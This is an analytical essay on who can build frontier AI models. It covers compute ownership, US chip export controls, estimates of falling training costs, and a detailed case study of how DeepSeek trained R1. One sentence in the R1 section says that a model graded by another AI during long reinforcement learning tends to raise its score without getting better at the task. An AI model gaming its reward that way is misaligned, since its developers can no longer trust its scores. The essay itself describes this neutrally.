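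On the same assumptions as before, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, or roughly 0.3 per cent of the 10 million or so outside the five laboratories. Most of those chips are busy, and many are too scattered for a large run, which needs thousands of closely connected chips. But the owners of the largest sites have far more than 29,000. Amazon's campus in Indiana held the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025, and its main user is Anthropic.

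Many organisations therefore have, or could rent, enough hardware for a large training run but have not produced a frontier model. Meta is the clearest case. At the end of 2025 it owned about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, more than OpenAI rented in total, but it was still trying to catch up. xAI agreed to rent its competitor Anthropic the entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year.

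Building the most capable models requires hardware, but the knowledge of how to use it is scarcer. This makes the chokepoint less secure than the capital figures suggest, because a rival needs years to build a data centre, whereas a single departing employee can take a research method with them. An organisation that already owns the chips could join the frontier soon after acquiring the method.

That reserve of hardware may shrink. Epoch AI gives a deliberately simple illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their holdings every year while the total triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. Epoch AI doubts that both growth rates can last that long without a transformation of the economy. But if the share rose even half that much, few other developers would have enough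 compute for a large training run.

### Researchers and data

Nobody publishes a count of the people who know how to train a frontier model, so the best measure of their scarcity is how hard companies try to hire them. In 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay packages and hand-delivered soup to them. He also promised that Meta's new laboratory would have "industry-leading levels of compute".

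That promise mattered because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how laboratories with little compute try to compete by inventing better methods. Its example is DeepSeek, whose inventions include a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. But an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one, and testing this takes a lot of compute. Talent can therefore replace some hardware, but only until the experiments become too big for the laboratory to run.

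Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 1857 in autumn 2026 on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which tests models on professional work. The leader scored 1866, a difference well within the margin of error. Meta's model still trailed Anthropic and OpenAI on the same organisation's broader index. A company with ample hardware and money therefore needed roughly a year to go from well behind the leaders to close behind them.

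Raw data is the weakest of the barriers. Moonshot, a start-up, assembled some 30 trillion tokens for Kimi K2.5. Data that someone has to make is more expensive. Generating synthetic problems takes compute, which is already in the research totals above, and creating reinforcement learning tasks in fields such as law or chip design takes experts. The research firm SemiAnalysis needed 14 specialised suppliers to produce 206 tasks for a benchmark, and training requires many more tasks that call for similar expertise. Developers disclose little about what they pay for training tasks. Rivals can avoid part of the cost through distillation.

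### Export controls on chips

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, and the special memory these chips need is also scarce. This gives governments a second chokepoint, further up the supply chain than the developers. The United States has used it against China since 2022. A guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' ability to obtain the compute for frontier AI.

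The controls can affect developers that no American safety law binds, but they impose no safety duties. A Chinese company that cannot buy enough chips develops models more slowly, but the shortage gives it no added reason to test them or protect their weights.

Export controls slow a follower mainly by making experiments harder to run. A determined company can gather enough chips for one large run, but sustaining ten times as much computing for research is much harder. The chips made for the Chinese market have also been worse. Nvidia's H800 matches the H100's peak speed but moves data more slowly, so Denain and Wu assume that developers get less useful work out of it. OpenAI spent about 35 times as much on research computing as MiniMax, but it's uncertain how much of that gap comes from the controls, since a start-up of MiniMax's size could not have paid OpenAI's bill even without them.

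The United States has changed its export controls on chips several times. The original rule of October 2022 required licences for advanced chips bound for China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, updated the rule with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment in December 2024. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing worldwide and covered some model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The administration also halted sales of the H20, a chip designed to fit under the American limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher (2025) recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

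The larger concession came in December 2025, when Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers and pay 25 per cent of the proceeds to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The following month, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the bureau's presumption of refusal for such licences with case-by-case review. The text in the Federal Register caps sales of each product to China at half the quantity shipped to American users, which is generous for a policy meant to limit a rival's compute.

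Chips and computing power also get past the controls in at least three ways. One is smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). Another is buying through a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. After the retreat from the Diffusion Rule, it was unclear whether such purchases needed a licence. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the bureau confirmed in May 2026 that they do.

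The last route is renting, since a Chinese developer can use chips in Malaysia or Singapore without importing any. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such compute have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts American companies operating there. At the same time, the bureau formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights.

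"Significant" means more than 12 million on the processing-power scale used in American export rules. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that many would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but only about seven months for one the size of Kimi K2.5's. If officials can enforce the limit, it will keep Chinese companies from renting a frontier-scale cluster abroad. A company behind the frontier could still rent enough chips to train a capable model if it were willing to wait, particularly if it used several unconnected data centres.

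### The frontier in late 2026

Three companies have the strongest public models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), an independent ranking from 17 November, places Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon follows with 60 points. The index combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. SemiAnalysis' *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra first but rates it poorly at software engineering. Anthropic's position is further evidence that model quality depends on more than chips, since the company had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025 and probably less than Google DeepMind.

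Meta, xAI and Moonshot are close behind. On 1 September, xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 61 in the Artificial Analysis ranking, tied with OpenAI's best model and five points below the leader. On 27 October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, compared with 58 for the leader and 50 for Google's best model. DeepSeek and Z.ai were much further back, at 32.

The number of companies that seem to be at the frontier depends on the test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) called the leading models "nearly indistinguishable", but it also warned that many benchmarks had become too easy to show differences between them. When Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to harder and mostly private tests in October, the gap between the leading model and the best model from an open-weight developer grew from 3 points to 12.

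In 2023 OpenAI led alone with GPT-4. By January 2026 its best model led Anthropic's by one point and Google's by two, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, and those three companies have held the top places in most rankings since. The companies just behind them have changed more. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the White House voluntary safety commitments. Inflection stopped competing within a year, when Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff. A law that had named those seven companies would still cover the three leaders and Meta, but it would miss xAI and the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

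## How fast does the cost of matching a given capability fall?

A company that can't afford a frontier training run this year may be able to afford an equally good one in two years, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. How long it has to wait depends on its budget and how quickly algorithmic efficiency improves.

Suppose a capability first appears in a model that took C₀ operations to train, and the compute needed to reproduce it then falls by a factor of g every year. After t years, reproducing it takes C₀/g^t operations. A follower that can spend B operations on a training run can match the capability once C₀/g^t has fallen to B, and solving for t gives the wait in years:

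t = ln(C₀/B) / ln(g)

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that first needed 10^26 FLOP needs 10^25 after about 1.3 years and 10^24 after about 2.6. If it improves threefold a year, those reductions take about 2.1 and 4.2 years.

The dollar cost of matching a capability falls faster than the compute required, because hardware also gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite evidence that machine-learning chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years. On that trend, the equivalent of a $140 million training run would cost $1.4 million after about 2.2 years at the sixfold rate, or 3.2 years at the threefold rate. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year.

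These sums cover only the final training run. A follower also has to pay for experiments, which used most of the research computing at all three companies that Denain and Wu studied.

### Why new dangers appear at the top and old ones spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown built a simple model of who gains from falling costs. Hardware turns an investment i into a number of operations, b = f_h(i), and algorithms turn those operations into performance, p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i)). Hardware and algorithms both improve, so the same investment buys more performance every year.

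This has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, achieves higher performance. Anthropic demonstrated the performance effect in 2026 when it advanced the frontier with training runs below 10^26 FLOP.

Their illustration has three actors with large, medium and small budgets. Suppose, for example, that a leading laboratory can spend 10^26 FLOP on each run, a smaller company 10^25 and a university group 10^24, and that efficiency improves sixfold a year. The laboratory reaches some dangerous capability first, the company reaches it 1.3 years later, and the university group 1.3 years after that. By then the laboratory can use the same budget to train a model that would originally have taken 10^28 FLOP, and any new danger that appears at that level is still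 beyond the other two.

Greater efficiency therefore supports the claim that the largest investors tend to find new dangers first, but it weakens the claim that those dangers will be slow to spread. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing large investors addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time", and that governments should use that time to prepare for wider access.

The simplest form of the model assumes that every budget stays constant, everyone has the same methods, and people use only AI models they have trained themselves. Relaxing the first two assumptions mostly favours the leaders, who have raised their spending faster than anyone else and now keep their methods secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Relaxing the third assumption favours followers, who can avoid the cost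 of training if someone publishes or steals the weights.

The leaders' advantage also shrinks wherever extra performance stops being useful. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, so bigger budgets have barely improved results since then and everyone else has caught up. Some hazards may have a similar ceiling. If a model can already guide a novice through every step of an attack, a better model adds little danger, and only the access effect still matters.

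### Measuring the rate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the usual starting point, estimates that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is a fall of a little under threefold a year. The estimate is based on more than 200 evaluations, from 2012 to 2023, of how well language models predicted the words in a standard collection of text. The paper fits these results to a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of data it was trained on. To capture progress over time, the equation lets each parameter and each piece of data count for more each year.

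The estimate leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models. It also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho, one of the estimate's lead authors, writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this assumption is clearly false and could bias the result substantially in either direction.

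Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured broader abilities. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

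The weak point is k, which rests on just 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama. The estimated annual fall is fourfold using only the Llama 2 models and twentyfold using only Llama 3.1. The full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

Both of these papers try to measure how fast the best methods improve. The preparation window depends more on how soon a follower can match an existing model, with whatever help it can get from that model. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, calls this catch-up progress. For each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index, Scher listed the models that reached the score with less training compute than any before them, then fitted a line through them. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median score and nearly 60-fold a year on a weighted average. For example,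 Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat the company's earlier Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the compute, seven and a half months later, which would be a pace of about 40-fold a year.

Trends fitted to so few models can give absurd results. Scher's method yields a twofold annual fall at one score and a 30,000-fold fall at another. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the training compute needed would fall more than 200-million-fold. It is more likely that xAI had used a lot of compute to make up for less efficient methods.

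Commenters on Scher's post also pointed out that developers of newer models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks, and that newer models often reason for longer, which moves part of the cost from training to use. The most persistent critic still expected the compute needed to match a leading open-weight model of September 2025 to fall about thirteenfold within a year. Scher's overall guess is twentyfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and 200-fold. Ho's is tenfold, with a range of twofold to 50-fold.

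### Better methods, better data or a stronger teacher

A tenfold annual gain is hard to reconcile with how little the design of language models has changed. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Ho finds it implausible that better algorithms alone could produce such a gain.

Much of the difference probably comes from data. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that developers have gained most by replacing raw web pages with carefully filtered text and synthetic examples aimed at the skills they want. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training small models with different combinations of published recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data cut the compute needed for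 a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

Because the datasets were public, a small developer could have made the same gains. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for poor text. But their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, about a millionth of the EU's threshold. They also think the recipes helped mainly by making very large runs possible.

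Distillation also inflates the measured rate. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Counting only the student's compute gives a gain of more than thirtyfold, but this ignores the compute used to train the teacher. Ho and colleagues therefore left models out of their sixfold estimate when public information showed that they were distilled.

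Scher included models trained on the outputs of stronger models. This is the better choice for judging how long a capability stays with the leaders, because followers will use any stronger model they can reach. But it makes the catch-up rate depend partly on the leaders' decisions. If the leaders stopped others from training on their models' outputs, followers would have to find the savings elsewhere.

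Compute is only part of the cost of matching a capability, because developers also buy data. Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data-related costs, including the tasks they use for reinforcement learning. A follower that pays experts to write better training problems may need a tenth of the compute, but its total costs will fall by less than that. Any estimate in FLOP leaves out this spending and so understates the cost of catching up.

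### Gains that small developers miss

The estimates so far assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the proportion saved by the most important improvements depends on scale. They removed recent innovations from a small modern language model, one at a time and then together, and measured how much more compute it needed. In total, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold. With estimates from other research included for improvements they couldn't test, the total at small scale was still below 100-fold, whereas the 2024 estimate by Ho's group implies a 22,000-fold reduction between 2012 and 2023.

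To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. If that trend is extended to a typical large training run of 2023, switching to the transformer would cut the compute needed 352-fold. A better balance between model size and amount of data would cut it another 3.7-fold. With the smaller innovations, the total reduction is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

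For a training run of only 10^16 FLOP, the decade's algorithmic progress could be as little as 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware. The researchers conclude that better algorithms have helped developers with large computing budgets far more than those with small ones.

Epoch AI's essay points out a large gap in this evidence. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the researchers had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of 2023 models. The study also ends in 2023, before reasoning models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because their compute budgets were growing. If so, developers who cannot get more compute have a reason to look for methods that work at small scale.

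The finding also protects less than it might seem to, because it applies best to individuals and university groups. By contrast, a company such as Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5, several hundred times the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues expect the large savings to appear. Followers of that size should get most of these savings, unless some newer methods help only at 10^26 FLOP and above. The formula is probably too optimistic for smaller budgets, because g shrinks as B does.

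| Estimate | What it covers | Annual fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 5.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining methods at the scale of 2023, extrapolated | 2.1-fold | 3.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier models, known distilled models left out | 6-fold | 1.3 years |
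| Scher, median | Cheapest model at each score, distillation included | 16-fold | 10 months |
| Scher, weighted average | Cheapest model at each score, distillation included | 57-fold | 7 months |

The highest rate in the table is 36 times the lowest, but the longest wait is only nine times the shortest, because the wait depends on the logarithm of the rate. The low estimates deliberately exclude help that real followers have, such as distillation and reinforcement learning. For a well-equipped follower, the guesses of Ho, Scher and Scher's critic all imply that the compute needed falls tenfold in about nine to twelve months, but none of them would be surprised by a much slower rate. If the compute needed only halved each year, which is the bottom of Ho's and Scher's ranges, a tenfold fall would take more than three years.

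### From the data centre to the gaming computer

Once someone has trained a model and published its weights, other people only have to pay to run it. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another paper led by Gundlach, finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for cheaper chips and competition between sellers, the researchers attribute about threefold a year to better algorithms.

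This is close to the 2024 estimate for training, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the match is a coincidence. This figure is for the cost of using a model, where the savings come mostly from distilling large models into small ones.

Prices per token have fallen faster still. OpenAI has put the decline at about fortyfold a year for a given level of intelligence. But the total cost also depends on how many tokens a model generates, and reasoning models generate many more. Qwen3-30B-A3B is less than half the size of Qwen2.5-72B and its tokens cost about the same, yet it is more expensive to run because its answers are much longer.

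Some capable models can run on a home computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming card that then cost under $2,500, could run open-weight models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index when it came out in December 2024. By the end of July 2025 a new version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, small enough to run on that card, scored 53.

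The real gap was probably wider than that. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, and on a test of graduate-level science the Qwen model still scored 71 to o1's 75. Osman (2026) makes a more recent, slower forecast in *The Desktop Frontier*, expecting a single RTX 5090 gaming card to run the equivalent of GLM 5.2, a large open-weight model from Z.ai, in roughly 18 months. Since Z.ai's models trail the leaders, the card would then be well over 18 months behind the frontier.

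Reasoning models and teams of parallel copies work against this trend, because they get better results by using more compute on each run. Each further improvement in performance tends to require several times as many tokens, so the best results quickly become expensive. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University describes a three-way trade-off for developers between pretraining, later training and use. The more developers rely on compute during use, the less a follower gains from the weights alone, since a gaming card that can run one copy of a small model cannot run a thousand copies of a large one.

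Scher doubts that the cost of use will hold back people who want to do harm, and cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critic replied that such tasks are small, and that cost matters a great deal for the hardest work models can now do. High costs are therefore a real obstacle to anyone who wants to run a long research programme or thousands of agents on a follower's model, but much less of an obstacle to an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

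## What did the release of DeepSeek-R1 show?

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. OpenAI had introduced o1 only 130 days earlier. DeepSeek had around 150 employees and was not one of the seven companies that had made safety commitments to the White House in 2023. It had reported that the final training run for the model R1 was built on cost less than $6 million. In the sell-off that followed, Nvidia lost a record $600 billion in market value in one day, TechSpot reported. CTV News attributed the sell-off to worry that cheap models could threaten the dominance of AI's leading companies.

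R1 is a good test of the assumption behind developer-focused rules that a company like DeepSeek can't catch up so quickly or so cheaply.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model it had released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V3 as a "mixture of experts". Its 671 billion parameters include many small sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Just 37 billion parameters are active for any one token, so training takes far less compute than the model's full size suggests. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in under two months, using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips.

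The next step was to teach the model to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a trial version, R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples to imitate. DeepSeek chose questions whose answers a program could check. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and the program compared it with the correct one. In programming, the model's code had to pass a set of tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check. It also avoided using another AI model to grade the reasoning, because a model in a long training run tends to find ways to raise its score without getting better at the task.

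The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the model's answers to the same question with one another. The model answers each question 16 times, and the program gives every answer a reward, r. GRPO then calculates how far each answer's reward lies above or below the group's average:

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the model gets 4 of its 16 attempts right, each right answer has an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. When all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. To keep training stable, GRPO limits how much each update can change the model and penalises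 it for differing too much from a recent copy of itself. An older method, PPO, also trains a second network, usually about as big as the model itself, to predict rewards. GRPO doesn't need that network, which saves memory and compute.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches without being shown how.

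R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the V3 base model, trained it on a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct worked solutions, added some 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, and trained the base model on both sets. In a last round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

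The finished R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, against 79.2 for o1, and 49.2 per cent on a test of fixing real software bugs, against 48.9 for o1. It scored lower than o1 on tests of graduate-level science (71.5 against 75.7) and factual knowledge (30.1 against 47.0). DeepSeek released R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the model. It also released several smaller models distilled from R1.

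### What the $6 million bought

In its papers, DeepSeek calculates each model's cost by multiplying the chip-hours used by $2, an assumed hourly rent for an H800. The company published V3's cost when it released the model, but disclosed R1's only in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

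| Training stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| V3: learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.20 million |
| Creating examples for R1 | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.08 million |
| **Total** | **2,935,000** | **$5.87 million** |

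Turning V3 into R1 took only about 5 per cent of the chip-hours used to train V3. A company that already had a strong base model could therefore add reasoning like o1's for about $300,000, plus the cost of working out how to do it.

The V3 report says that its figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. The totals also leave out salaries and the trials that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model, with older A100 chips, before it attempted R1. Denain and Wu put the share of research computing spent on final runs at 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai. If DeepSeek's share was similar, the total in the table implies, as a rough estimate, that its research computing cost about $26 million to $48 million. This is several times the headline figure, but at most about 1 per cent of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024.

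Before reinforcement learning, training R1 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, calculated as six operations per active parameter per token, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning probably added no more than about 5 per cent, judging by its chip-hours. R1 therefore took about a third of the compute at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, about a thirtieth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's law, and about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

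These numbers are consistent with each other, since they imply a believable rate of about 340 trillion operations a second for each H800. However, they come from DeepSeek itself, and outsiders can check only the size of the published model, not how much text DeepSeek trained it on, as Amodei noted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay written within days of R1's release.

### How much hardware did DeepSeek have?

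In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) of the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek's total resources. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading, bought 10,000 A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted their export, and set up DeepSeek as a separate company in May 2023. Patel and colleagues believed that by January 2025 the two companies shared about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with the weaker H20 apparently making up the rest. The researchers estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. They were confident only that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

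Some news reports then presented the $1.6 billion as the true cost of R1, which is as misleading as the $6 million figure. A company uses its chips for years and for many purposes, and these also ran High-Flyer's trading models and processed requests from DeepSeek's customers. The H800s and H100s alone could supply about 175 million chip-hours a year. The runs in the table used less than 2 per cent of that, so either DeepSeek used most of its hardware for other work or the estimate is too high.

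Patel and colleagues also suspected that the original R1 paper omitted the compute because the figure would have revealed a larger stock of chips. The later disclosure makes this look unlikely, because DeepSeek used 512 chips for the reinforcement learning and the two main runs together took less than 12 days. Any large undisclosed use of compute would have to have been in the experiments before those runs.

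DeepSeek had a small staff but far more computing power than a university or an ordinary start-up, and a rich parent company that didn't need outside investors. R1 is poor evidence that anyone with $6 million can match a frontier developer, but much better evidence that a company with very good engineers and a few hundred million dollars' worth of chips can. Many companies could afford the chips.

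### Breakthrough, trend or stockpile?

Some evidence supported the most dramatic interpretation of R1's release, that a small outsider had broken the leaders' hold on AI. Four days after its release, R1 tied for first with o1 and a Google model on one ranking by Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Patel and colleagues credited DeepSeek with innovations that the leading laboratories had not yet achieved, and expected those laboratories to copy them almost immediately.

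Amodei disagreed, calling V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. If the cost of a given capability fell about fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, an equally good model should have been three or four times cheaper by the time DeepSeek trained V3. Amodei also judged V3 weaker than Sonnet, by a margin worth about a factor of two in training cost. V3 could therefore cost an eighth as much as Sonnet without beating the trend. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits Amodei's figure for Sonnet. Amodei thought the new thing was that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected saving.

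R1 impressed Amodei even less. Companies had only just begun to use reinforcement learning to teach reasoning, so raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He called this a "crossover point" at which several companies could build good reasoning models, and expected it to pass quickly as the leaders spent more. Patel and colleagues made a similar prediction, and pointed out that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1 to much less attention.

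Amodei ran a competitor of DeepSeek, was arguing for tighter export controls and didn't reveal exactly what Sonnet had cost. But the estimates of algorithmic progress in the previous section support a trend of at least fourfold a year, and the $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported for R1 bears out his guess that this stage was "probably very cheap". Amodei meant to show that DeepSeek had not changed the economics of AI, but a trend should worry a regulator more than a lucky breakthrough would, because it will keep producing models like R1.

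Others explained R1 by DeepSeek's stockpile of chips. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, and DeepSeek probably bought its supply before then. Amodei thought that any H100s DeepSeek had must have been smuggled, though Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied with the controls. If the stockpile explains R1, the controls came too late to stop it but could still stop its successors. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) drew nearly the opposite lesson, that a shortage of chips was pushing Chinese engineers to use them more efficiently and might be speeding up China's progress. The V3 report offers some support for this, since DeepSeek worked hard to keep its chips busy while they waited for data from one another, and slow links between chips are the H800's main weakness. But if Patel and colleagues are even roughly right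 about DeepSeek's hardware, the company was not as short of chips as this explanation requires.

### DeepSeek's record since R1

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. One American model also cost 35 per cent less to use, on average, for similar performance.

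The Commerce Secretary announced these results as proof that "American AI dominates", so CAISI had an obvious political reason to rate DeepSeek poorly. Its next evaluation is harder to dismiss. In April 2026 DeepSeek released a preview of V4, and CAISI tested the larger version, V4 Pro, on benchmarks chosen before it saw any results. It found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which put it about eight months behind the frontier. Despite this political incentive, CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven tests.

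| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, non-public set) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench, non-public) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

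V4 Pro nearly matches the leader on the well-known public tests in the first three rows but falls far behind on the rest. This helps explain the more flattering estimate in DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which put the model 3 to 6 months behind the frontier in reasoning. R1's reputation also rested mainly on public tests of mathematics and programming, so the 130-day gap may understate how far behind o1 it was in general.

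Amodei had estimated that V3 was seven to ten months behind the American models of its day. Sixteen months later, CAISI's estimate for V4 was in the same range. DeepSeek had therefore stayed about as far behind, as we would expect if the cost-curve explanation is right. Amodei's claim about a "crossover point" looks half right. DeepSeek didn't match the frontier in four months again, but it and other Chinese companies kept building good reasoning models long after he expected the opportunity to close.

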